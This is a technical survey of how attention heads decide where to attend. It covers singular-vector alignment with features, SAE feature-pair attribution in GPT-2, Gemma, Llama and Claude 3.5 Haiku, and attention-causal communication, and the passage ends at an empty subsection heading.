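Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, gave one reason to expect a head's singular vectors to match features. Among matrices of a given norm with only one pair of singular vectors, the one that gives two particular vectors the highest score has its singular vectors in the same directions as those two. If a head has to attend whenever one feature is present at the query and another at the key, training may therefore make those two features a singular pair.

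Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested this in a toy model where they could observe the features. They started from a small network that squeezes many features into a vector with fewer dimensions and then tries to recover their strengths. To this they added one attention head. Each token is a sum of features with random strengths, and the head has to reproduce an attention pattern whose scores are

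$$\sum_i \sum_j T_{ij}\, a_i c_j,$$

where $a_i$ and $c_j$ are the feature strengths at the query and the key. This has the same form as the sum over feature pairs in a real attention score, except that the experimenters choose the weights $T_{ij}$. Training adjusts the feature directions and the QK matrix together, to reduce errors in both recovery and attention.

Without an attention head, 20 features in 10 dimensions formed ten pairs of opposites, one pair per dimension. The researchers then added a head that had to attend when one particular feature was at the query and another at the key. After training, its QK matrix had a single large singular value, whose query-side direction matched the first feature and whose key-side direction matched the second. In a larger run, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to attend to 20 pairs, with target weights falling from 26 to 7. All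 40 features aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the order of the targets. The unequal targets probably helped, because the SVD could have mixed pairs with equal targets.

Alignment persisted despite changes in the number of features, the size of the head, the context length and the balance between the two training goals. It failed when each feature appeared in fewer than about 4% of tokens, because the attended pairs then occurred together too rarely for the head to learn them.

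For a single attended pair, Franco and colleagues also have a theorem. Let the columns of $F$ be all the features that can appear at the query and those of $G$ all the features that can appear at a key, and let $f_1$ and $g_1$ be the attended pair. The trained QK matrix then has rank 1, and its singular vectors are

$$u_1 \propto (FF^T)^{-1} f_1, \qquad v_1 \propto (GG^T)^{-1} g_1.$$

The inverse matrices "whiten" the features, which turns each singular vector away from directions crowded with other features, so those features activate the head less often. For example, suppose $FF^T$ is four times as large along one axis as along another, and $f_1$ lies halfway between the two. The singular vector tilts towards the axis where $FF^T$ is smaller and has a cosine of 0.86 with $f_1$. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, whitening does not turn the singular vector and the alignment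 is exact.

In the proof, training reaches its lowest possible loss only if the head's attention pattern matches the target pattern on every input. Because attention uses a softmax, two patterns match only if their scores differ by the same constant at every key. Since the random tokens vary in all directions, only one QK matrix can satisfy this for all of them. The target pattern, however, comes from a matrix that already has the whitened rank-1 form, which is the least-squares solution for responding to one feature pair and no other. The theorem therefore shows that no other matrix does as well on that target, but it doesn't show that every head trained to detect a feature pair must end up with this form.

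The theorem covers one pair, and several pairs can align only if their features are nearly perpendicular. In the toy model with one attended pair and 10 dimensions, training made the two attended features perpendicular to the other 18, which shared the remaining 8 dimensions. Franco and colleagues attribute this to the recovery task, because overlapping features interfere with one another when the network recovers their strengths. They prove for a small case that if overlap carries a penalty and a perpendicular arrangement fits the attention target as well as any other, the best solution is perpendicular.

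In a run with four attended pairs, the pairs aligned in order from strongest to weakest. The strongest pair's query-side singular vector settled around step 1,500. The next pair's vector kept moving until about step 4,000, and then its feature abruptly turned to match it. In a real language model, many heads read the same residual stream, and a feature that one head must keep separate may overlap with a feature that matters to another. The toy model has only one head, so it can't show how such conflicts turn out.

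Features in real models are also spread less evenly. Franco and colleagues measured this unevenness in GPT-2 using the directions of SAE features. Their measure is zero for a perfectly even spread, and in GPT-2 it was between 10 and 55, depending on the layer. Their bound on how far the singular vectors can stray from uneven features requires values well below 1, so it doesn't apply to GPT-2.

In another experiment, they therefore fixed the toy model's features, stretched them along a random direction to reach GPT-2's level of unevenness, and trained only the head. Even near the top of this range of unevenness, the attended features had a mean cosine above 0.75 with their best-matching singular vectors. A random direction in ten dimensions already has an average cosine of about 0.6 with the closest of ten perpendicular vectors, so this match is less impressive than it looks. Reversing the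 whitening improved it considerably.

Two further toy experiments address complications in real heads. Under RoPE, the QK matrix depends on the distance between tokens, but features still aligned with the singular vectors of the matrix for distance zero. The head mostly used the coordinates that RoPE rotates slowly to represent features whose targets didn't depend on position. When a head had more feature pairs to handle than dimensions, the weakest pairs shared one pair of singular vectors, while most of the others kept their own.

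### A prediction to test in real models

If a head's features line up with its singular pairs, and only a few of those features are present at two tokens, then only a few terms in the sum over $n$ should be large. Franco and Crovella call this sparse attention decomposition. Researchers can check for this sparsity even though nobody has a list of GPT-2's true features to compare with its singular vectors.

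They looked for this sparsity in GPT-2 small, in cases where a head put more than half its attention weight on a single token. For each score, they discarded the largest set of terms that summed to zero or less. Usually 20 or fewer of the 64 terms remained, and often only two or three. These prompts came from the indirect object identification (IOI) task, but they also found similar sparsity on the openings of 256 ordinary documents.

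The number of singular vector pairs a head used fitted its known function. In GPT-2, head 4.11 (layer 4, head 11), a previous-token head, relied mostly on one pair, while head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, consistently used about six. Head 3.0, a duplicate-token head, used a broad set. Franco and Crovella expected this, because checking whether two tokens are identical means comparing them in many directions. A short list of singular vectors will not explain such a head's attention. In head 9.9, a name mover, the strength of the key-side signal separated names from other words, which is some evidence that the directions the head uses carry a recognisable meaning.

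Because only differences between scores affect the attention pattern, Franco and colleagues decompose relative attention, which is a position's score minus the average score of the other positions. With $m$ positions,

$$\tilde{s}_j = s_j - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i \neq j} s_i.$$

If the scores are 4, 2 and 1, the relative attention on the first position is $4 - 1.5 = 2.5$. Any position that receives more than an equal share of attention, $1/m$, has positive relative attention, but a position with positive relative attention doesn't always receive more than that share. Because the score is linear in $x_k$, one can decompose relative attention by replacing $x_k$ with its difference from the average of the other positions' vectors. This removes the contribution of any singular pair that adds the same amount to every position's score.

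They applied this to Pythia-160M, a small language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. They examined 12 heads that earlier work had identified as part of the IOI circuit, using a prompt in which Simon gives a basketball to Andrew. The decomposition became sparser during training, as it had in the toy model. By the end, one to four singular pairs were typically enough to rebuild a head's relative attention. They also found that few pairs were enough for most of GPT-2's heads across 128 IOI prompts.

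These counts can make a decomposition look simpler than it is. They give the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total, and negative terms lower the total. If the terms are 5, 3, 2, −4 and −3, the total is 3 and the first term alone exceeds it, so the count is 1 even though the other four terms are not negligible. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing the sizes of all 64 terms. It also showed growing sparsity in Pythia.

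Franco and colleagues used this second measure to check whether the sparsity came only from a few very large singular values, which could make any decomposition look sparse regardless of the tokens. They randomly rotated the two sets of singular vectors while keeping the singular values, and the sparsity that had developed in training disappeared. The large terms also often belonged to the smallest singular values, which is further evidence against that explanation. The singular vector pairs that look strongest in a head's weights may therefore not be the ones that determine where it attends on a given text.

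The results confirm a prediction of alignment, but don't directly show that any singular vector in Pythia or GPT-2 is a feature. The control establishes that the residual vectors and the singular vectors fit together in a particular way. Other arrangements might produce the same fit. For example, Franco and colleagues note that some singular vectors may follow directions shared by many features, rather than any single one. Researchers have to inspect a direction to see whether it means something, and edit it to see whether the head depends on it. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) relies on singular vector directions to trace circuits.

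### Finding signals between heads and within them

Editing is where an earlier study is strongest. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, wanted to find out from the weights how one head in GPT-2 small influences another. They used the IOI circuit, in which S-inhibition heads turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. Elhage and colleagues had proposed a composition score for such links. If $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ belongs to the earlier head and $W_{QK}$ to the later one, the score for a link through the later head's query is

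$$\frac{\lVert W_{OV}^T W_{QK}\rVert}{\lVert W_{OV}\rVert\,\lVert W_{QK}\rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is high if the earlier head writes in directions that strongly affect the later head's queries.

The score was mostly noise when applied to whole heads, and heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random ones. Merullo and colleagues then split the earlier head's OV matrix into its singular components and scored each one. One component of inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average in its link to name mover 9.9, and each of the other inhibition heads also had one dominant component. Although these components come from the earlier head's OV matrix, the later head's QK matrix determines which ones score highly.

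The researchers measured how much more attention the name mover gave to the correct name than to the repeated one. Deleting the dominant component from a single inhibition head reduced this difference by 7–14%, except in head 7.3, where it had little effect. Keeping only the dominant component in each inhibition head left a difference of about 0.3, compared with 0.7 in the unedited model. Keeping only the component with the largest singular value in each head left 0.04. As in Pythia, the strongest direction in a head's weights was not the one that mattered most for the task.

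They could also control the name mover directly by replacing an inhibition head's output with its dominant output direction, scaled by a number they chose. Scaling it one way turned the name mover's attention away from the first name, and scaling it the other way turned it away from the second, regardless of which name was correct. The direction therefore carries a signal about position, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that position mattered more than the name's identity. Other components and random heads did not have this effect.

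Since editing a subspace can create effects that never occur in normal operation, Merullo and colleagues also patched these directions between closely matched prompts. This shrank the gap between the two names' output scores by 97.5% and switched the model's answer in 35% of cases. Patching a direction optimised for this purpose by gradient descent gave 111.5% and 45.1%. The weight-derived directions came close to these figures without being chosen for a large effect, so their effect is less likely to be an artefact of the edit. The results don't prove that the name mover reads the signal directly, because the edited output also reached the layers in between.

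The same signal helps the model recall items from lists. In the "laundry list" task, the prompt names several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model must name the missing one. Varying the dominant components of three inhibition heads together moved the name mover's attention from object to object. Each object had its own region in this three-dimensional space, and with nine or ten objects the regions became small and fragmented.

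Setting the components to the region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, it raised accuracy to about 51%, roughly the unedited model's accuracy with four. The experimenters had to know where the right answer was to choose the region. The improvement therefore shows that the signal can direct attention correctly, and that the model often fails to set it correctly by itself.

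With this approach, Merullo and colleagues found no dominant component linking a previous-token head to the keys of an induction head, even though this connection is one of the best understood in transformers. They also could not compute the composition score for queries and keys under RoPE, which most current models use, because the score requires a single fixed QK matrix.

A single head may also use different singular directions for different purposes. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) studied this in GPT-2 small by giving every singular direction in the attention heads and MLP layers an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. They trained these weights to preserve the model's output while using as few directions as possible. On the IOI task, the reduced model kept about 9% of the directions and reached 70% accuracy, compared with 79% for the full model, and the two models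 gave the same answer 77% of the time. The method did worse on a number-comparison task, where it kept about 5% of the directions and the answers agreed only 33% of the time.

Ahmad and colleagues describe three directions in name mover head 9.6. One separates names, which have an average projection of +3.5, from action words such as "went" and "gave", which average −4.4. Another responds strongly to names, often more so at the first mention. In one prompt, "Kevin" scored 5.2 at the first mention and 2.1 at the second. The third, which has the largest singular value, responds almost entirely to the first token of the text, and other heads have a similar direction.

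Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the head performs several independent computations. However, all three directions could serve a single job, which is to find names and attend to the first token when there are none. The labels are also based on which tokens project strongly onto each direction, and the training procedure measured the model's output, not the head's attention. They acknowledge that they have not established what each direction causes.

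### Passing known features through the weights

One can start with features that already have labels instead of trying to interpret singular vectors. An SAE supplies thousands of directions $f_i$, and for every pair one can calculate the fixed factor from the sum over feature pairs, $f_i^T W_{QK} f_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculated these values for SAE features in three models, using the heads of the next layer. For each query-side feature, they applied a softmax across all the features in the dictionary, as though each were a token the head could attend to. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten best-matching keys receive more than 95% of this simulated attention. They call it a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten queries that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their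 simulated attention on average.

| Share of SAE features, averaged over layers | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query specialists | 39.5% | 53.8% | 9.8% |
| Key hubs | 2.9% | 6.2% | 0.9% |

These percentages depend heavily on the method. A feature needs to pass the threshold in only one head, and lowering the query threshold from 95% to 25% raises the share in Llama from 9.8% to 28.8%. Liu and Deng also rescale each feature to the standard size of a whole residual vector, as if nothing else were present at the token, before computing queries and keys. They show that this hardly changes how features rank, but a softmax depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

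Dictionary size also matters. Llama's SAE has 32,768 features, twice as many as Gemma-2-9B's, so each feature has more competitors. A larger dictionary may also split one feature into several. If two features each represent half of the original vector, each gets half the original's scores. A lead of 6 points over a competitor, for example, means about 400 times as much attention. Halving it to 3 points reduces that to about 20 times as much. The low figures for Llama may reflect its SAE more than its attention heads.

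The features that Liu and Deng select from the weights affect attention when the model runs. They removed each feature on a text that activated it strongly, and compared the result with removing an ordinary feature of similar size at the same token. Removing a query specialist changed the attention pattern more than removing the ordinary feature in 93–100% of cases, depending on the layer, and the typical effect was at least 43 times as large. Removing a key hub had the larger effect in 88–98% of cases, and the typical effect was 9 to 37 times as large, although the hub's average attention weight usually changed by less than 0.003.

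These effects on attention are direct because no other component lies between the edited residual stream and the next layer's heads. The comparison shows that a query specialist influences where a head attends, but it doesn't test the pairings because it doesn't show whether the head attends to the ten features that the weights favor.

In Gemma, features that strongly promote a coherent group of words tend to have weaker links to attention than other features. The features with the most influence on attention may therefore be the hardest to name, which is a problem for any explanation that relies on labels.

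The strongest individual links in Gemma-2-2B support this. In one head of layer 13, a feature labelled "conditional phrases or questions" matches itself with a value of 0.33, and one for technical performance metrics matches itself with 0.32. The two values between these features are both about −0.33. Other pairs of features in the same head, such as one for LaTeX commands and one for conjunctions, have four similarly patterned values. A single pair of singular vectors would produce this pattern if one feature projected positively onto both vectors and the other negatively. The four values may then reflect one distinction that the labels don't capture.

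In another head of that layer, the links are weaker and the labels rarely seem related. One of the strongest links is between numerical patterns in lists and references to surfaces.

The OV circuit is easier to interpret than the QK circuit. In the OV circuit, a feature for constants in mathematical expressions suppresses one for social equity, perhaps because "equal" has a different meaning in mathematics. A feature for scientific research promotes one for completed actions, which fits how scientists usually write. An OV link connects a feature to its effect, so a reader can judge whether the effect makes sense. A QK link is harder to judge because it only raises or lowers one position's score, and the effect of that change depends on the scores of all the other positions. Poor automatic labels and the omission of RoPE, which changes the links with distance, add to the difficulty.

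With 16,384 features, a single head has about 268 million possible links between features, but Liu and Deng estimate that only a few hundred features are active on a real text. A strong link has no effect if its two features never occur in the same text, and a weak one can decide where the head attends if both features are very active. The weights determine what a head could respond to, but the features present at a sentence's tokens determine which links matter there.

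## Attributing attention on one prompt to pairs of features

A single prompt activates only a small fraction of a model's features, so the sum over feature pairs is short enough to inspect. One can calculate every term in an attention score and sort the terms by size to see which pairs contributed most.

The attribution graphs of early 2025 did not attribute attention to pairs of features. Each node in such a graph is a feature that is active on the prompt, and each edge measures how much one feature influences a later one. The graphs hold attention patterns fixed and sum the influence that passes through all the heads, so an edge between two token positions doesn't show which heads carried the influence or why they attended there. Kamath and colleagues concede that this made the graphs useless for many prompts, because where the heads attended was the most important part of the computation.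 Some newer work has the same limitation. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in the image generator FLUX.1, treats attention weights as constants and calls explaining them "a separate, harder problem".

### From one score to a ranked list

Kamath and colleagues call their method QK attribution. They train an SAE on the residual stream at each layer, then pick one head, one query position and one key position. They use the SAE's decomposition of the two residual vectors to calculate every term in the attention score, including those that involve the bias or the reconstruction error.

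They then list the terms by magnitude, with a label for the component on each side. Adding up all the terms that share a feature shortens the list but hides what the feature was paired with. Terms that involve the SAE's error have no meaningful label and can make up much of the score even when the SAE is fairly good. For example, if the named features supply 80% of what a head reads at each position, pairs of named features account for only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the score.

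Before this method was applied to Claude, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, wrote attention scores in GPT-2 small as the same kind of sum. They decomposed the output of each attention and MLP layer separately, so they knew which layer had produced each feature. One of their prompts was "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." At the second "Web", an induction head in layer 5 attends to the first "M". The largest terms in its attention score paired a "Web" feature at the query with a "previous token was 'Web'" feature at the key, which matches the standard account of how induction heads work.

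Their result on the indirect object identification (IOI) task was less expected. They compared the usual prompt with a version that swaps the first two names, so that "Mary" comes either before or after "and". The model used the same heads in both versions, but with completely different features. When "Mary" came after "and", the name movers' keys relied on a feature for an entity that follows "and". When "Mary" came first, the model relied on a feature for the likely main topic of the text. Ge and colleagues call this account non-rigorous, and they based it on attribution without editing the features. Still, it is a reason not to infer that two prompts share a mechanism just because they use the same heads.

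Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, also studied the IOI circuit, using SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers. They report finding intermediate variables with a causal role in the task. Kamath and colleagues credit earlier work with the same basic strategy, and see their own contribution as exploring it in more depth and adding a systematic way to choose which heads to examine.

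### Finding the heads behind an edge

Explaining a head's attention is only useful if the head contributes to the behavior in question. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate each head's share of every edge in the attribution graph, which they call its head loading. Take a source feature with direction $f_s$ and strength $a_s$ at one position, and a target feature with direction $f_t$ and strength $a_t$ at another position, one layer later. The part of the edge that passes through attention is

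$$\sum_{h} a_s\, a_t \,\big(f_t^T W_{OV}^{h} f_s\big)\, A^{h}_{t,s},$$

where $A^h_{t,s}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ gives the source position when it reads from the target position. Each term in the sum is one head's loading.

Suppose the strengths are 4 and 2, and two heads both have an OV factor of 0.5. If the first head gives the source position an attention weight of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.05, their loadings are 3.2 and 0.2. A head has a high loading only if it attends to the source and its OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. QK attribution then explains the attention weight.

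The formula works only if the two features are a single layer apart. In the earlier graphs, features could be many layers apart, and an influence could pass through a chain of heads. With 12 heads per layer, an influence that crosses five layers can go through any head or skip attention at each layer. This gives $13^5$ routes, or about 371,000, without counting the different positions along each route. Placing features at every layer splits these chains into single-layer steps, so heads can share an edge only by acting in parallel.

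Kamath and colleagues tried two other ways of cutting the chains. One added SAE features for each attention layer's output to the earlier graphs, and the other replaced the attention layers with a trained substitute. Both accumulated errors from layer to layer, until the error nodes dominated the attributions. SAEs on the residual stream avoid this buildup, but they don't make the MLP layers linear, as the transcoders in the earlier graphs did. The researchers therefore have to approximate the MLP layers' effects with gradients, and the approximation may hold only for inputs close to the prompt being studied.

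### Induction: "Aunt Sally"

Kamath and colleagues found that a small set of heads carried the edges from the earlier "Sally" to Claude 3.5 Haiku's prediction in the sentence about Aunt Sally. The terms in those heads' scores suggested two rules working together, one that raises the score of any name and one that raises the score of aunts' and uncles' names in particular.

To test the second rule, they chose the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads. They scaled the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the vectors those heads use to compute their attention scores. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

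The edit left the heads' values unchanged, so it could affect the answer only by changing where the heads attended. This is causal evidence that the features drive attention on this prompt. A comparison with another feature that is equally active at "Sally" would strengthen this evidence, because a large enough change to the keys of so many heads might disrupt copying regardless of what the feature represents.

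Kamath and colleagues suspect that they had to steer this many heads partly because of self-repair, where a head in a later layer starts attending to "Sally" when an earlier one stops. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't steering, they needed to steer fewer than half as many for the same effect. A good part of the 3–10% therefore seems to be needed to prevent compensation. The experiment shows that the heads as a group depend on the feature, but it is weaker evidence about any single head.

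Induction also needs an earlier step, in which information about "Aunt" moves to the token "Sally". The edges for this step mostly connect an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature, and nearly all of the strong ones run through the same heads. The largest terms paired "first name" features at the query with features at the key for titles that precede a name, such as "Aunt" and "Mr.", which suggests that these heads don't go by position alone. Kamath and colleagues report no steering experiment for this step, so the explanation rests on attribution. They also point out that it is incomplete. If a text mentions several people with titles, "Sally" should attend to the nearest title, and the feature pairs alone don't explain how it would.

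A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows that one score can contain several independent matches. At the second "Mary", the model predicts "Sue". In the relevant heads, a "Mary" feature at the query interacts with a "token after 'Mary'" feature at the key, and the "name of aunt/uncle" features at the query and key interact with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", are weak. This pattern requires at least two pairs of singular vectors, because with only one pair, any query feature that projected strongly onto the query-side vector would interact with both key features. This description omits several other interactions that Kamath and colleagues saw, and the evidence again comes only from attribution.

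Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads in large models match tokens that are merely similar, but left open what counts as similar. Part of the answer is that, on these two prompts, the heads match the kind of name as well as the exact preceding token, which heads in GPT-2 also match.

### Opposites

The second case is a French prompt, *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is"), which Haiku completes with "grand". The earlier attribution graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features but did not show how a feature could turn into its opposite. Kamath and colleagues had guessed that some heads invert meanings. The loadings partly supported this, since a limited set of heads carried the small-to-large edges.

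The attributions for these heads identified "opposite" features at the query and "adjective" features at the key, among others. Suppressing the "opposite" features on the query side made *grand* much less likely. The model began to predict French synonyms of "small", such as *peu* and *faible*, and, with stronger suppression, *petit* itself. Suppressing the "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

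These edits show that both kinds of feature affect the answer through the heads' queries and keys. They don't test the inversion, which would happen in the OV circuit. The synonyms suggest that the model still had the meaning "small" available at the final position and lost only the part of the computation that reverses it. Kamath and colleagues describe the effect on the predicted word, which is a less direct measure than the heads' attention weights.

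### Multiple choice

In the third case, the prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The old graph traced this answer to the token "B" in the list of options but didn't show how the model chose that option.

Kamath and colleagues had proposed that the model copies the letter "B" onto the tokens of "1945", marks those tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and later attends to the marked tokens to retrieve the letter. The attributions supported the last step. In the heads that carry the letter forward, "correct answer" features at the key interact with the constant bias at the query, so these heads have some tendency to attend to correct answers on any text. The "correct answer" features also interact with a query feature that Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) labels "need-MCQ-answer", which is active when the model is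 about to answer a multiple-choice question.

They tested this by editing the key side across the tokens of each option. In one experiment they suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B, and in two others they also added those features to option A or option C. The model's answer changed with the steering, and they consider the mechanism validated. Adding the features to a wrong option usefully complements removing them from the right one, because damage to the heads alone wouldn't explain why the model switched to the option that received them.

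The origin of the "correct answer" feature is less clear. The graph suggests that it combines features for "1945" with features for the end of World War II in the question. But error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens, and Kamath and colleagues could not follow the mechanism further.

A forum post, *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, argues that such a feature can't be the main mechanism in general. If the options come before the question, the model processes them without access to the question, so it can't yet mark one as correct. Some models still answer well in this order. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct got 98.6% of one set of easy questions right with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. For three combinations of Llama model and question type, the post also lists the heads that supply at least 80% of the direct effect on the correct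 answer, and these lists were nearly identical for the two orders.

The first argument seems right, and it limits the "correct answer" explanation to prompts where the question comes first. The second is weaker, because the same heads can read different features on different prompts, as they did when Ge and colleagues swapped the names in GPT-2's prompt. The post acknowledges that its analysis couldn't tell the two apart. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the answer-selection head in Haiku also matches quite different sets of features on ordinary text. Lieberum and colleagues had earlier studied multiple-choice heads in Chinchilla and found low-rank keys.

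### When refusal features compete for the same heads

The *Circuits Updates*, which Anthropic presents as preliminary work, tested the multiple-choice mechanism on a larger set of 129 questions with two options each. Haiku answered every question correctly when it was asked alone. When a statement before each question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing.

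The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. The information was still in the model, but the heads that normally retrieve it no longer attended reliably to the right option. Their attention scores contained a new negative term from the interaction between a "refuse and redirect" feature at the query and "harm detection" features at the key. In a typical answer-selection head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average of 1,000 random feature pairs. The interaction between "refuse and redirect" and "correct answer" was negligible, which rules out the explanation that the refusal feature suppresses correct answers as such.

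| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No harmful statement | 100% |
| Harmful statement | 48.1% |
| Harmful statement, "refuse and redirect" suppressed | 93% |
| The same, but only in the queries of some middle-layer heads | 93% |
| Harmful statement, "harm detection" added to the wrong option | 81% |

The fourth row is the best evidence, because the edit affects only the queries. Suppressing the feature also shifted the answer-selection heads' attention back towards the correct option. These results and the size of the dataset make this one of the better-supported claims about what drives attention in Haiku.

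The result in the last row depends on competition in the softmax. Adding "harm detection" to the wrong option lowers its score, so the correct option gains weight without being edited. The reverse edit, removing "harm detection" from the correct option, did not consistently restore the answer. The model may spread its assessment of harm over more features and layers than the researchers steered. They also found that part of the SAE-style decomposition's error interacts with "refuse and redirect" in ways they haven't characterised.

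### Concordance and discordance heads

The last of the four cases from Kamath and colleagues is a yes-or-no question. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for the expected mechanism, in which the model first recalls the color of bananas and then compares it with the stated color.

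They traced the "Yes" back to a "plausible properties of things" feature, and the "No" to a "discordant statements" feature. Both received strong input from features on the word "banana", and these inputs were too similar to account for the different answers. But the inputs came through different sets of attention heads. A set they call concordance heads carried the input in the yellow case, and a set they call discordance heads carried it in the red case. Both sets attend from the color word back to "banana".

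| Features at the color word and at "banana" | Concordance heads' score | Discordance heads' score |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow, banana | Raised | Lowered |
| Red, banana | Lowered | Raised |

The comparison therefore happens in the QK matrix. Whether the two features are compatible determines which set of heads attends to "banana", and each set then writes its own answer through its OV circuit.

For the intervention, the researchers kept the yellow prompt and edited only the query-side input to these heads, adding one "red" feature and suppressing one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No" at moderate steering strengths. This is the clearest of the four cases because the researchers targeted features and heads identified by the attribution, and both the attention and the answer changed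 as predicted.

Scaling the output of even one such head could flip the answer, and combining several strengthened the effect. Turning a "No" into a "Yes" through the concordance heads took more steering than the reverse. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a statement may have to pass several checks to count as correct, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. The experiments don't test this explanation.

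The same heads seem to check arithmetic. Given "18+5=23?", the concordance heads attend more strongly from "23" to "5" than to "6" in the false version, and the discordance heads do the opposite. The relevant feature at the query represents numbers separated by an interval of 5. It raises the concordance heads' score when paired with "5" and lowers it when paired with "6". Again, the model doesn't appear to compute the sum before checking it. For arithmetic, though, the evidence consists only of attention patterns and attributions, with no reported edits to the features.

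The eigenvalues of the QK matrix, which don't depend on the SAE, are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. If $v$ is an eigenvector with a real eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $v^T W_{QK} v = \lambda \lVert v \rVert^2$, so having $v$ at both positions raises the score when $\lambda$ is positive and lowers it when $\lambda$ is negative. The signs are therefore roughly what we would expect for heads that respond to agreement and disagreement. It remains unclear how many kinds of property these heads can check.

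### Where attributions can mislead

The quality of an attribution depends on the dictionary of features it uses. In a joint review by researchers from several AI labs, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues observe that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into many separate features. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs for addition show a collection of lookup-table features instead. The training objective rewards transcoders for preserving information but not geometry. SAEs have a similar objective, so a head that reads one continuous quantity could appear in a QK attribution as a long list of feature pairs that look unrelated.

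Steering doesn't fully settle whether a feature is a natural unit of the model's computation or an arbitrary part of something larger, because pushing the residual stream along the feature's direction may well change a head's attention in either case. The "name of aunt/uncle" experiment shows that the direction affects attention, but it gives less support to the feature's label.

The sign of a term is also easy to misread. Liu and Deng found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the combined scores between SAE features are negative in almost every layer. A negative term doesn't necessarily reduce attention to a token, because attention depends only on differences between scores. The follow-up on harmful questions accounted for this by comparing the correct option with the wrong one. A ranked list for a single pair of positions doesn't include such a comparison.

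These attributions may also not extend beyond the prompts studied. Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" because they can show how a model computes 57 + 39 without showing how it adds two numbers in general. Luger and colleagues give an example for attention. Haiku's tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and one early head attends from the second part to the first. Attributions on individual examples paired a feature for the three final digits with a feature for "1", which suggests that the head treats all years from 1000 to 1999 alike. But when the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

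The four original cases all come from one proprietary model, and at the time of the joint review nobody had reproduced the attention method on open models. Liu and Deng's ablations in Gemma and Llama more broadly support the premise that SAE features steer attention, but none of them tested a named pair of features like those in Haiku.

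## Tracing an attention decision back to earlier components

A ranked list of feature pairs shows what a head matched at two tokens, but not how those features got there. For example, GPT-2's S-inhibition heads reduce a name mover head's attention to "John" by writing a signal that ends up in the name mover's query. Wang and colleagues found those heads by patching one path after another, but in principle a single run of the model contains the same information. The residual vector is a sum of what earlier components wrote, so the attention score splits into one term per component. This split requires no training and leaves no reconstruction error, unlike a split into SAE features.

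Tracing an attention score back to earlier components is difficult because nearly every component contributes a term to it. Franco and Crovella observed in GPT-2 small that most earlier heads write something into the subspace from which a later head computes its queries or keys. They therefore looked only for heads that wrote along the few singular vectors their sparse decomposition keeps for a score. This first version of the method, from 2024, left out the MLP layers and attention to the first token.

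### Attention-causal communication

A year later, the same researchers formalized the question as attention-causal communication (ACC). When a head attends from one token to another, the task is to find the smallest subspace and the smallest set of earlier components such that the head would not have attended there if those components had written nothing into that subspace. In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella identify two obstacles. There are infinitely many subspaces to search, and the softmax makes the attention weight a nonlinear function of the terms.

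ACC considers only subspaces spanned by the head's singular vectors. It replaces the attention weight with relative attention, which is a position's score minus the average score of the others. It picks the fewest singular pairs whose terms add up to the full relative attention, and then the fewest component contributions within that subspace that add up to the same total.

Removing these contributions leaves the position with a relative attention of zero or less. Because the exponential function is convex, the position then receives at most an equal share of the attention. This guarantee supports Franco and Crovella's claim that the signals have a provable causal relationship to attention patterns.

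But relative attention makes ACC remove more than necessary. Suppose a head can read from eleven positions, one scoring 6, one scoring 4 and nine scoring 0. The first position gets 86% of the attention. Its relative attention is 6 minus the mean of the other scores, 0.4, so ACC has to remove contributions worth 5.6 points. Removing 4.15 would already bring the position down to an equal share, because the position scoring 4 would then take most of the attention, so the extra contributions that ACC selects are noise.

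### ACC++ step by step

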